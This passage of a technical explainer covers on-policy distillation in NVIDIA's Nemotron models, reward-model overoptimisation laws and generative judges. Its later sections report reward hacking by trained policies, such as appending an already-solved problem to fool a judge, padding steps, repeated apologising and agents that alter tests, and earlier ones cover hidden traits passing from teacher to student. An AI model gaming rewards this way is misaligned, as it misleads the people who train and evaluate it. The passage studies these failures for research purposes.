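Suppose the student is about to write the first word of the email to the flatmate, and only three words are possible. The signal for a word is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

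| First word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 50% | 10% | −1.61 |
| Hi | 30% | 60% | +0.69 |
| Hey | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |

If the student writes "Sorry", the update makes that word less likely in this position, whereas writing "Hi" makes "Hi" more likely. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the three signals average −0.52, so the reverse KL here is 0.52 nats. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

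In GRPO, every token in an email shares one advantage, so a tactful sentence later in the email also raises the advantage of a clumsy greeting. In distillation, the teacher scores the greeting separately. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

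Distillation also takes little compute, because the teacher processes the student's answer once without generating any text, and no GenRM has to reason about pairs of answers. GRPO needs a group of answers to each prompt to compute an average, but for distillation NVIDIA used only one answer to each of 1,024 prompts per batch and found no benefit from using more. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team on a mathematics contest, where reinforcement learning raised a small model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

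### When teacher and student are too different

A teacher's scores are useful only if the student's answers are similar enough to the text the teacher was trained on. NVIDIA developed its teachers and student in parallel, and many of the agentic and reasoning teachers were trained on their own SFT data. When NVIDIA distilled directly from these teachers, the results were poor. Its explanation is that the student's answers differed too much from the teachers' training data, which made the teachers' probabilities unreliable.

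NVIDIA's remedy was a warmup, a short SFT stage in which the student trains on data like the teacher's. The table compares distillation with and without the warmup.

| Benchmark | Student before | Distilled without warmup | Distilled with warmup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

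On office work, the student closed 31% of the gap to its teacher without the warmup and 86% with it. On the expert questions, the warmup made almost no difference. NVIDIA suggests that the reasoning teacher had gained abilities from extra data the student had never seen, and scoring the student's own attempts cannot teach a line of reasoning the student almost never tries.

Experiments on small models support this explanation. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, gave contest problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after distillation. With one teacher, its accuracy on a single try rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But with up to 1,024 tries per problem, the original student could solve every problem the distilled one could, so distillation had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

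*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the strongest teacher is not always the best one, and that a wide gap between teacher and student can turn the teacher's signal into noise. The teacher's scores need to separate the student's good answers from its bad ones.

NVIDIA did not report a warmup test for chat. The mismatch was probably smaller there, because in the published recipe the RLHF teacher starts from the student itself and trains only on its own answers. The teacher mostly learns to prefer some replies that the student could already write over others, such as a draft with one apology over a draft with three. On-policy distillation transfers this kind of skill well.

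### What Ultra's results say about chat

NVIDIA's tables for Ultra include no benchmark of general chat preference. The closest are tests of handling long conversations, following precise instructions and admitting ignorance.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLVR | After first distillation | After second distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Challenge (multi-turn conversation) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
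| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

On Multi-Challenge, the student gained 2.5 points in the first iteration and 1.0 in the second, and finished half a point above its teacher. That lead means little, since NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point as noise when comparing reasoning models.

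These gains are also weak evidence about the chat (RLHF) teacher. In the published recipe, Multi-Challenge prompts go to the instruction-following and factuality teacher. The chat teacher handles only the prompts that the GenRM judges, both with and without private reasoning. If NVIDIA divided the prompts the same way for the full model, the Multi-Challenge rise from 60.3 to 63.8 came mainly from the instruction-following and factuality teacher, and the tables don't separately measure the chat teacher's contribution.

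Multi-Challenge does not separate strong models well either. Of the six other open models that NVIDIA tested, five scored between 63.0 and 64.1.

### Two stages for Nemotron 3.5 Super

When NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3.5 Super, scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while chat improved slowly. NVIDIA therefore split the distillation into two stages.

The first stage ran for 30 steps with 512 prompts per step. The alignment teacher, this model's chat specialist, handled 20% of the prompts. The agentic teacher handled 35%, the reasoning teacher 25%, and a vision teacher most of the rest. The second stage ran for 40 steps with 1,024 prompts per step and concentrated on chat and vision. NVIDIA stopped using the agentic and reasoning teachers and raised the alignment teacher's share to 30%.

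To keep the student from losing its other skills, NVIDIA used a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student from the start of each stage. It acted as the teacher for 5% of prompts in the first stage and 10% in the second. At first it had no effect, because the student and its copy were identical. If the student drifted, the copy's scores pulled it back.

The alignment teacher handled about 15,400 prompts across both stages. With one answer per prompt, that is as many answers as Ultra's published recipe generates in 7.5 steps of RLHF. Transferring a chat style therefore takes much less data than teaching it by reinforcement learning.

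In the second stage, NVIDIA also made the scores less extreme by replacing the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the email example, the target for "Sorry" becomes 42% instead of 10%, and the signal shrinks from −1.61 to −0.17. No signal can fall below −0.22, however low the teacher's probability for a word, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate an update.

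Results from human votes are mixed. Text Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes on the chatbot comparison site, has rated both models using a system like chess ratings. The ratings for Nemotron 3.5 Super are preliminary.

| Text Arena rating | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 1445 ± 7 | 1413 ± 12 |
| Adjusted for style | 1426 ± 7 | 1420 ± 12 |
| Adjusted for factuality | 1386 ± 12 | 1441 ± 20 |

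On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, which uses a model as the judge, 3.5 Super beat Ultra by 18 points. But it trails by 32 points in the raw votes from the site's visitors, so they would prefer Ultra's answer about 55% of the time. Adjusting for style lowers Ultra's rating by 19 points and brings the two models level, which suggests that length and formatting won Ultra some of its votes. The adjustment for factuality favours 3.5 Super.

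### Whether a teacher's flaws reach the student

If the GenRM tends to select responses with headings, the chat teacher may learn to add them even to short emails. The distillation objective rewards the student for matching the teacher, so it reinforces this habit in the student just as it would a useful one.

The mathematics makes the risk clearer. If the chat teacher perfectly maximised the RLHF objective, its probabilities would be the reference policy's multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ for each prompt. The distillation objective on a chat prompt would then be

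$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi^{T}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on the student, and the rest is the RLHF objective divided by $\beta$. Distilling from an ideal teacher would therefore amount to training the student on the GenRM's scores, including their errors. Real teachers stop well short of this ideal, so the student would learn only the errors its teacher had learned.

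No one appears to have published a direct test of this for chat, which would involve overoptimising a chat teacher against a reward model, distilling it, and asking people whether the student had picked up the same faults. The nearest evidence, from 2025 and 2026, concerns simpler traits and smaller models.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a teacher to favour one animal, such as bears, using documents that described it as the animal people love most. A student then continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher scored its tokens using the reverse KL. The researchers screened out passages that mentioned the animal, but the student still became more likely to name it as a favourite than students of a control teacher did. A few hundred different passages, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

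The student seems to pick up most of the preference from the probabilities that the teacher gives to words the student does not write. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. A preference for headings or flattery would be easier to pass on than a hidden preference for bears, because nobody filters headings out of chat answers, and the teacher scores them directly.

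Tang and colleagues also found that the strength of a trait in the teacher only imperfectly predicts how much of it the student will acquire. When the statements about the animal were moved from the end of each document to the start, the teacher remained about as biased, but substantially less of the bias transferred to the student. Developers who test a chat teacher for a bad habit therefore cannot assume that the student will show it to the same degree.

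Transfer is stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model. In a related experiment, students trained on number sequences that the teacher had written. When both came from the same model, 97% of students showed more of the preference than any control student, compared with 19% when their initial weights and the order of their training data differed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows the same kind of inheritance on seven further tasks, using students that share the teacher's base model. Ultra's chat teacher and student are also closely related.

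The main reservation is scale, since most of the students in Tang and colleagues' experiments had 160 million parameters, over 3,000 times fewer than Ultra. Their method also compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, while NVIDIA scores only the token the student wrote. This second difference matters less, because Cui and colleagues show that both methods push the student in the same direction on average, and NVIDIA's is only noisier. Askin and colleagues (2026) have used the noisier version to study whether misalignment passes between models, but misalignment is also a different trait from eagerness to please a judge.

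A student can even end up with a flaw that its teacher hardly has, because the teacher may give high probability to text that it would never have started writing itself. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means behaviour the teacher considers likely, but that behaviour can include such text. Cui and colleagues found such a flaw when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a smaller one mathematics. The teacher hit the length limit in 2.1% of its own answers and never produced severe repetition. After distillation, the student hit the limit in 99.4% of its answers, and 38% contained severe repetition.

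The cause was the teacher's scoring, which even before training gave the highest scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers. Once a text has repeated itself several times, another repetition is easy to predict. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out answers that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about three points. An SFT warmup also helped.

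A chat student is unlikely to collapse this visibly, because it already writes fluent answers, but a milder collapse is possible. If a draft opens with flattery, the teacher may assign a high probability to more flattery in the next sentence, even if it would not have opened that way.

One way to block bad habits is to check the teacher's guidance. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) warn that a teacher can give high probability to plausible but wrong solutions. They use a verifier to decide when the student should learn from the teacher. When answers were short, this improved results on reasoning and coding by 2.9 points over plain distillation. There is no such verifier for an email, and if developers used the GenRM instead, it would approve the habits that the teacher had learned from it.

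Some features of NVIDIA's process should weaken the transfer of both good and bad habits from the chat teacher to the student. The chat teacher scores only some of the prompts, distillation stops before the student fully matches its teachers, and the self-anchor limits change in the areas it covers.

A behavior in the released Ultra model would be hard to trace to the chat teacher. The shared RLVR run also used the GenRM to judge chat, so the student may have learned to write responses the GenRM scores highly before distillation began. Separating the two sources would require comparing the student before distillation, the chat teacher, and the student after distillation on the same prompts. NVIDIA has released only the student after distillation.

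## Overoptimisation within a single round

During a round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The gold reward usually rises at first. How far it rises, and whether it later falls, depends on the reward model's errors and how strongly the policy is optimised.

### Why the highest score also selects errors

A proxy score can be treated as an answer's true quality plus an error. An answer can win a best-of-n selection because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and most winners owe something to both. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Answers that score $c$ points above average are then better than average by

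$$c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

points, on average. If errors vary as much as quality does, half of any lead in score is error. An email to the flatmate that scores two points above average is really only one point better. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it holds approximately for small errors that never exceed a fixed limit. With errors like these, the scores exaggerate the gain, but more selection always helps.

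Rare, very large errors are worse. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it rates answers containing a certain stock phrase above all others. The phrase appears in 1% of answers and is unrelated to their quality. The table compares this judge with two others by the average true quality of the answers each one selects, in standard deviations above the policy's average.

| n | Perfect judge | Normal errors as large as the differences in quality | Perfect judge with the stock-phrase fault |
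|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

With 16 answers, the faulty judge does better than the one with normal errors, because only 15% of groups contain the phrase. With 256 answers, 92% of groups contain it, and in those groups the judge selects only from the answers that contain it. A search for the highest score will find this fault, which a test on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss.

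If the reward model had only this one fault, quality would recover at much larger n, because many of the answers would contain the phrase and the best of them would win. But if its errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a larger search keeps finding larger errors. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error, and the winner's quality drifts back towards the average.

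The average quality of the selected answers does not fall below that of all sampled answers as long as the reward model's errors are independent of quality, because a better answer still has a better chance of being selected. Optimisation can make answers worse than they were at the start only if the reward model overrates worse-than-average answers, such as an email that apologises five times.

### The founding experiment

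Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

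They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast overoptimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

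Normally distributed errors alone cannot explain a falling curve. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies trained on other reward models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

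One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n selected the right answer, a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected a pothole, which had the highest proxy score, 0.95, but also a higher gold score than the sponge, 0.55. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. It also doesn't capture cases in which people's choices fail to reflect what they want.

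### A worked case

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, values chosen only for illustration. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.67$. This is a KL divergence of 2.78 nats, or about best-of-43. The gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 0.83$ standard deviations.

| n | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
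| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early loses little. Best-of-16 gets 96% of the maximum gain with little more than a third of the samples needed to reach the peak. Going past the peak also loses little at first, but at about n = 180,000 the whole gain is gone. For comparison, a perfect judge choosing among 43 answers with normally distributed quality would gain about 2.2 standard deviations.

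For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$. With the same coefficients, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 10.3$, or 106 nats, and its height is $\beta d = 3.1$. This height is not comparable with the 0.83 for best-of-n, because the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. But the position of the peak reflects a real difference, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise.

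One reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence, such as a shift from "Hi" to "Hello". A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked slightly higher.

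### What a larger reward model or more data changes

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size and attribute the improvement to a smaller $\beta$ alone. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If a larger judge halved $\beta$ to 0.15 in the worked case, the peak would double to 1.67 and move to $d = 3.33$, where the smaller judge's gain falls back to zero.

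More preference data also helped, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

Policy size had a surprisingly small effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards, and they warn that their laws may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

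### A law for the amount of preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, asks how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. It starts from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy learns about them only through $M$ comparisons, and may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

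$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from data arises because the comparisons contain no information about answers outside them. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the policy cannot do better on average than the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and setting $m = 2pM$ gives almost the same expression as the limit.

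The limit from the KL budget comes from an inequality that holds for every positive number $t$:

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A policy can come close to these limits, for example by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, comparing every pair among them, and favouring the highest-ranked answers that suit the prompt. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. This also holds when the comparisons are noisy, although more of them may be needed.

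To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold model. The proxies, which gave one score per answer, were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, covering up to 1,000 prompts from LMArena. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 8,192 answers. The researchers then found the highest average gold reward each proxy could reach through best-of-n selection.

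This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results are not enough to choose between it and $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when labels were noiseless. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained slightly less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

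If the law is right, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Where the two laws disagree

Under both laws, the gold reward initially rises in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The newer theory also caps the initial slope at $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 when gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the worked case with $\alpha = 1$ is well within the limit.

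The formulas differ after the peak. Those of Gao and colleagues bend downwards and eventually become negative. The newer formula levels off once $K$ passes $\log(1 + 2pM)$, because it describes the best result that the data allow. In its ideal case, an answer's proxy score equals its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the average proxy score raises the average gold reward by the same amount. A real proxy is a trained network whose errors a policy can exploit, and the theory does not model those errors. The experiment also leaves out the fall, because it fits only the peak for each proxy. Finding that peak requires gold scores, which developers usually lack.

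The laws also differ in how they depend on data and model size. Gao and colleagues saw little benefit below 2,000 comparisons and no clear pattern above that, while the newer law fits one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards. Stronger starting models may explain part of this, since a modern Qwen3 model might need fewer examples than a small GPT-3 model to learn what people like. Reward-model size is central to the older law but does not appear in the newer limit, which applies to any method of learning from the comparisons. Size can still affect the fitted constants in the newer experiments.

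A developer using the older law to decide when to stop would estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and stop at the peak. A developer using the newer law would let the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons, this budget is 12.6 nats if every answer suits every prompt, but only 5.7 nats if one in a thousand does. Nobody knows the value of $p$ for chat, so the newer law is more useful for planning how much data to collect than for choosing a stopping point.

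Neither law rests on human judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so it does not show whether its law holds when reinforcement learning leads to answers that the starting policy would almost never write. Both studies used proxies that output a single number, so neither measures how a GenRM behaves under optimisation.

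### Judging well and rewarding well

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* argues that GenRMs reduce reward hacking, based partly on their accuracy on fixed sets of answers. During RLHF, however, the policy changes in response to the GenRM's scores and can shift towards answers that the GenRM scores incorrectly.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy on a fixed set predicts how well it trains a policy. They chose creative writing, which has no automatic checker. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. The gold model then relabelled other pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train two kinds of proxy judge at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used SFT to train answer-only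 judges to name the better story immediately, and GRPO to train reasoning judges to write out their reasoning first. They call both kinds generative reward models because both give the verdict as text.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO, a form of iterative DPO. For each prompt, the current policy wrote two stories, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. They saved a sample of the policy's stories every ten steps for about 460 steps. The gold model compared the saved stories, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

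The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges at every size, but the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight matched settings. A positive gap in the table favours the answer-only judge.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
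| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average gap was 126 points, which means the gold model would rate the answer-only judge's policy higher about 67% of the time. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

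Even among reasoning judges, a more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with versions of one judge saved at different stages of the judge's training. The version that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

The kind of error a judge makes can explain this. Suppose two judges each misjudge 20% of pairs, so they would tie on a fixed test. The first makes scattered mistakes, which push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. The second is wrong whenever a story opens with a dramatic line, so its mistakes all push the policy the same way. As dramatic openings spread, more pairs contain them and the second judge is wrong more often. Raychev and colleagues did not measure whether their reasoning judges made more of these consistent errors.

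### How far the result goes

The study does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold model may also favour the answer-only proxies, which came out ahead, because it too is an answer-only judge trained by SFT. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in only 42 of 80 comparisons. No people compared the stories. Each setting had a single training run, so the intervals in the table reflect the sampling of comparisons but not variation between training runs.

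A study on mathematics problems suggests the opposite. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model, all by SFT. One explained its verdict on each step of a solution, one gave only the step verdicts, and one gave only an overall verdict. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 41.1% with the judge that explained its verdicts, 34.0% with the one that gave only step verdicts, and 33.5% with the one that gave only an overall verdict.

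On a fixed test of finding the first error in a solution, the judge that wrote explanations scored 65.7, while the judge that gave only step verdicts scored 67.5. In both studies, the judge with the lower test score trained the better policy, though reasoning helped in mathematics and appeared to hurt in fiction. That difference fits results on judge benchmarks, where written reasoning helps more with calculations than with ordinary chat. An email to a flatmate is more like fiction than mathematics, but it can also contain checkable errors, such as the wrong rent.

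The fiction study's results therefore weaken NVIDIA's inference from good benchmark results to resistance to reward hacking, but they do not contradict its conclusion. NVIDIA compared GenRMs with Bradley–Terry models, which Raychev and colleagues did not test. NVIDIA's judges are also much larger, learn from human labels, and give graded scores. To justify the inference for chat, someone would need to train copies of the same policy, one against a GenRM and one against a Bradley–Terry model, and have people compare their answers at several points during training.

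The evidence is stronger for using a large judge. NVIDIA built a larger one for Ultra after seeing capable policies exploit weaker reward models more often. In the fiction study, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one, so gains continued after the judge was larger than the policy. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

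The fiction study also partly supports NVIDIA's observation about stronger policies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, while the 8-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak at about step 130 and then declined. With answer-only judges, larger policies simply achieved higher gold ratings. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected where the peak occurred, but they measured this by KL divergence, not training steps, and used a different kind of judge.

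### How policies have exploited learned rewards

The most blatant exploit occurred in the mathematics study, where Rahman and colleagues at first did not check the layout of the policy's solutions. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it had already solved correctly. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks. With the two judges that checked individual steps of a solution, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. With the judge that gave only an overall verdict, the collapse came later, after about 400 training steps. A chat model could do something similar by avoiding a hard request and adding a polished answer to an easier one.

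Two other exploits came from the way the researchers combined the judge's verdicts. One version of the reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct. A solution with one wrong step out of five earns 0.32 from this part, while one with one wrong step out of 20 earns 0.38. The policy therefore split simple arithmetic into more and more steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Another version, which used the same judge, divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the policy put the whole solution into one step.

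A reward can also fail when it doesn't come from a trained judge. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding each solution for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 attempts. This worked at first, but after about 150 steps the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the reward because all the attempts agreed.

In an example closer to ordinary chat, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers with apologies highly. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. This reward model gave a single number per answer, so the case doesn't show that a GenRM would make the same mistake. A GenRM could mention the excessive apologies in its analysis, but its scores might not reflect the criticism.

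Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of:

- **Surface features:** the policy adds things that tend to accompany good answers, such as length, formatting, politeness or agreement with the user. The apologies belong here.
- **Shortcuts in reasoning:** the policy reaches an acceptable answer without doing the work, for example by guessing and then inventing a justification.
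- **The judge:** the policy exploits the judge's blind spots or manipulates it, as in the appended problems.
- **The environment:** an agent with access to tools changes the tests or records that determine its reward.

The survey describes these as escalating as models become more capable. For a chat teacher without tools, the first three matter most, and surface features are the hardest to rule out because they are often useful. One apology may improve an email about overdue rent, and a heading may help in a long answer. These features become a problem when the policy uses them too often, which a judge cannot detect by comparing one pair of answers at a time.

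In the fiction study, Raychev and colleagues examined stories that a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote at the point in training when the gold model rated it highest. The policy was trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, and 94% of the stories began with the same line. Any one of them might have seemed well written to a reader who saw no others, and the gold model compared stories two at a time.

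## Overoptimisation across repeated rounds

Between rounds, developers can correct the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them further. If they don't, each round continues the optimisation of the last, and the total amount of optimisation grows much faster than the number of rounds.

### How selection compounds

Suppose that each round trains the policy to reproduce its own best-of-n distribution exactly, and that the reward model never changes. Let $F(r)$ again be the probability that an answer from the starting policy scores $r$ or less. After one round, that probability is $F(r)^n$. The second round takes the best of n answers from the improved policy, which raises the probability to the power n again. After k rounds it is

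$$F_k(r) = F(r)^{n \cdot n \cdots n} = F(r)^{n^k}.$$

This is the formula for a single best-of-$n^k$ selection from the starting policy. Sessa and colleagues use this result to justify repeating BOND with a small $n$, because a large $n$ requires many samples and magnifies any error in the estimated percentiles.

Applying the same result to best-of-16 shows how quickly overoptimisation can build up. The table uses the best-of-n curve for gold reward, with illustrative coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

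| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single selection | KL from the starting policy (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-16 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | best-of-256 | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| 3 | best-of-4,096 | 7.3 | 0.51 |
| 4 | best-of-65,536 | 10.1 | 0.15 |

Three rounds of best-of-16 use 48 answers per prompt but select as strongly as a single round of best-of-4,096. The gold reward rises in the first round and falls in each later one. A developer who compared each policy only with the previous one would miss this decline, because in every round the new policy wins 94% of the reward model's comparisons and moves 1.8 nats from its predecessor. A KL penalty measured from each round's starting policy has the same weakness, because it allows the same distance again in every round.

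Three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64, which is close to the peak of the gold reward curve. A fourth round lowers the gold reward to 0.77. Choosing from fewer samples per round takes more rounds to reach the same point on the curve, which gives developers more chances to stop.

Compounding also limits how long developers have to correct a fault. In the example of the judge that ranks any answer with a stock phrase first, suppose again that 1% of the starting policy's answers contain the phrase. The share rises to 15% after one round of best-of-16, 92% after two and practically 100% after three. If developers make the judge rank the phrase last after the second round, one more round cuts the share to 28%. After the third round, it is too late for this correction to work because the policy almost never writes an answer without the phrase for the judge to select.

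### Where real training departs from the formula

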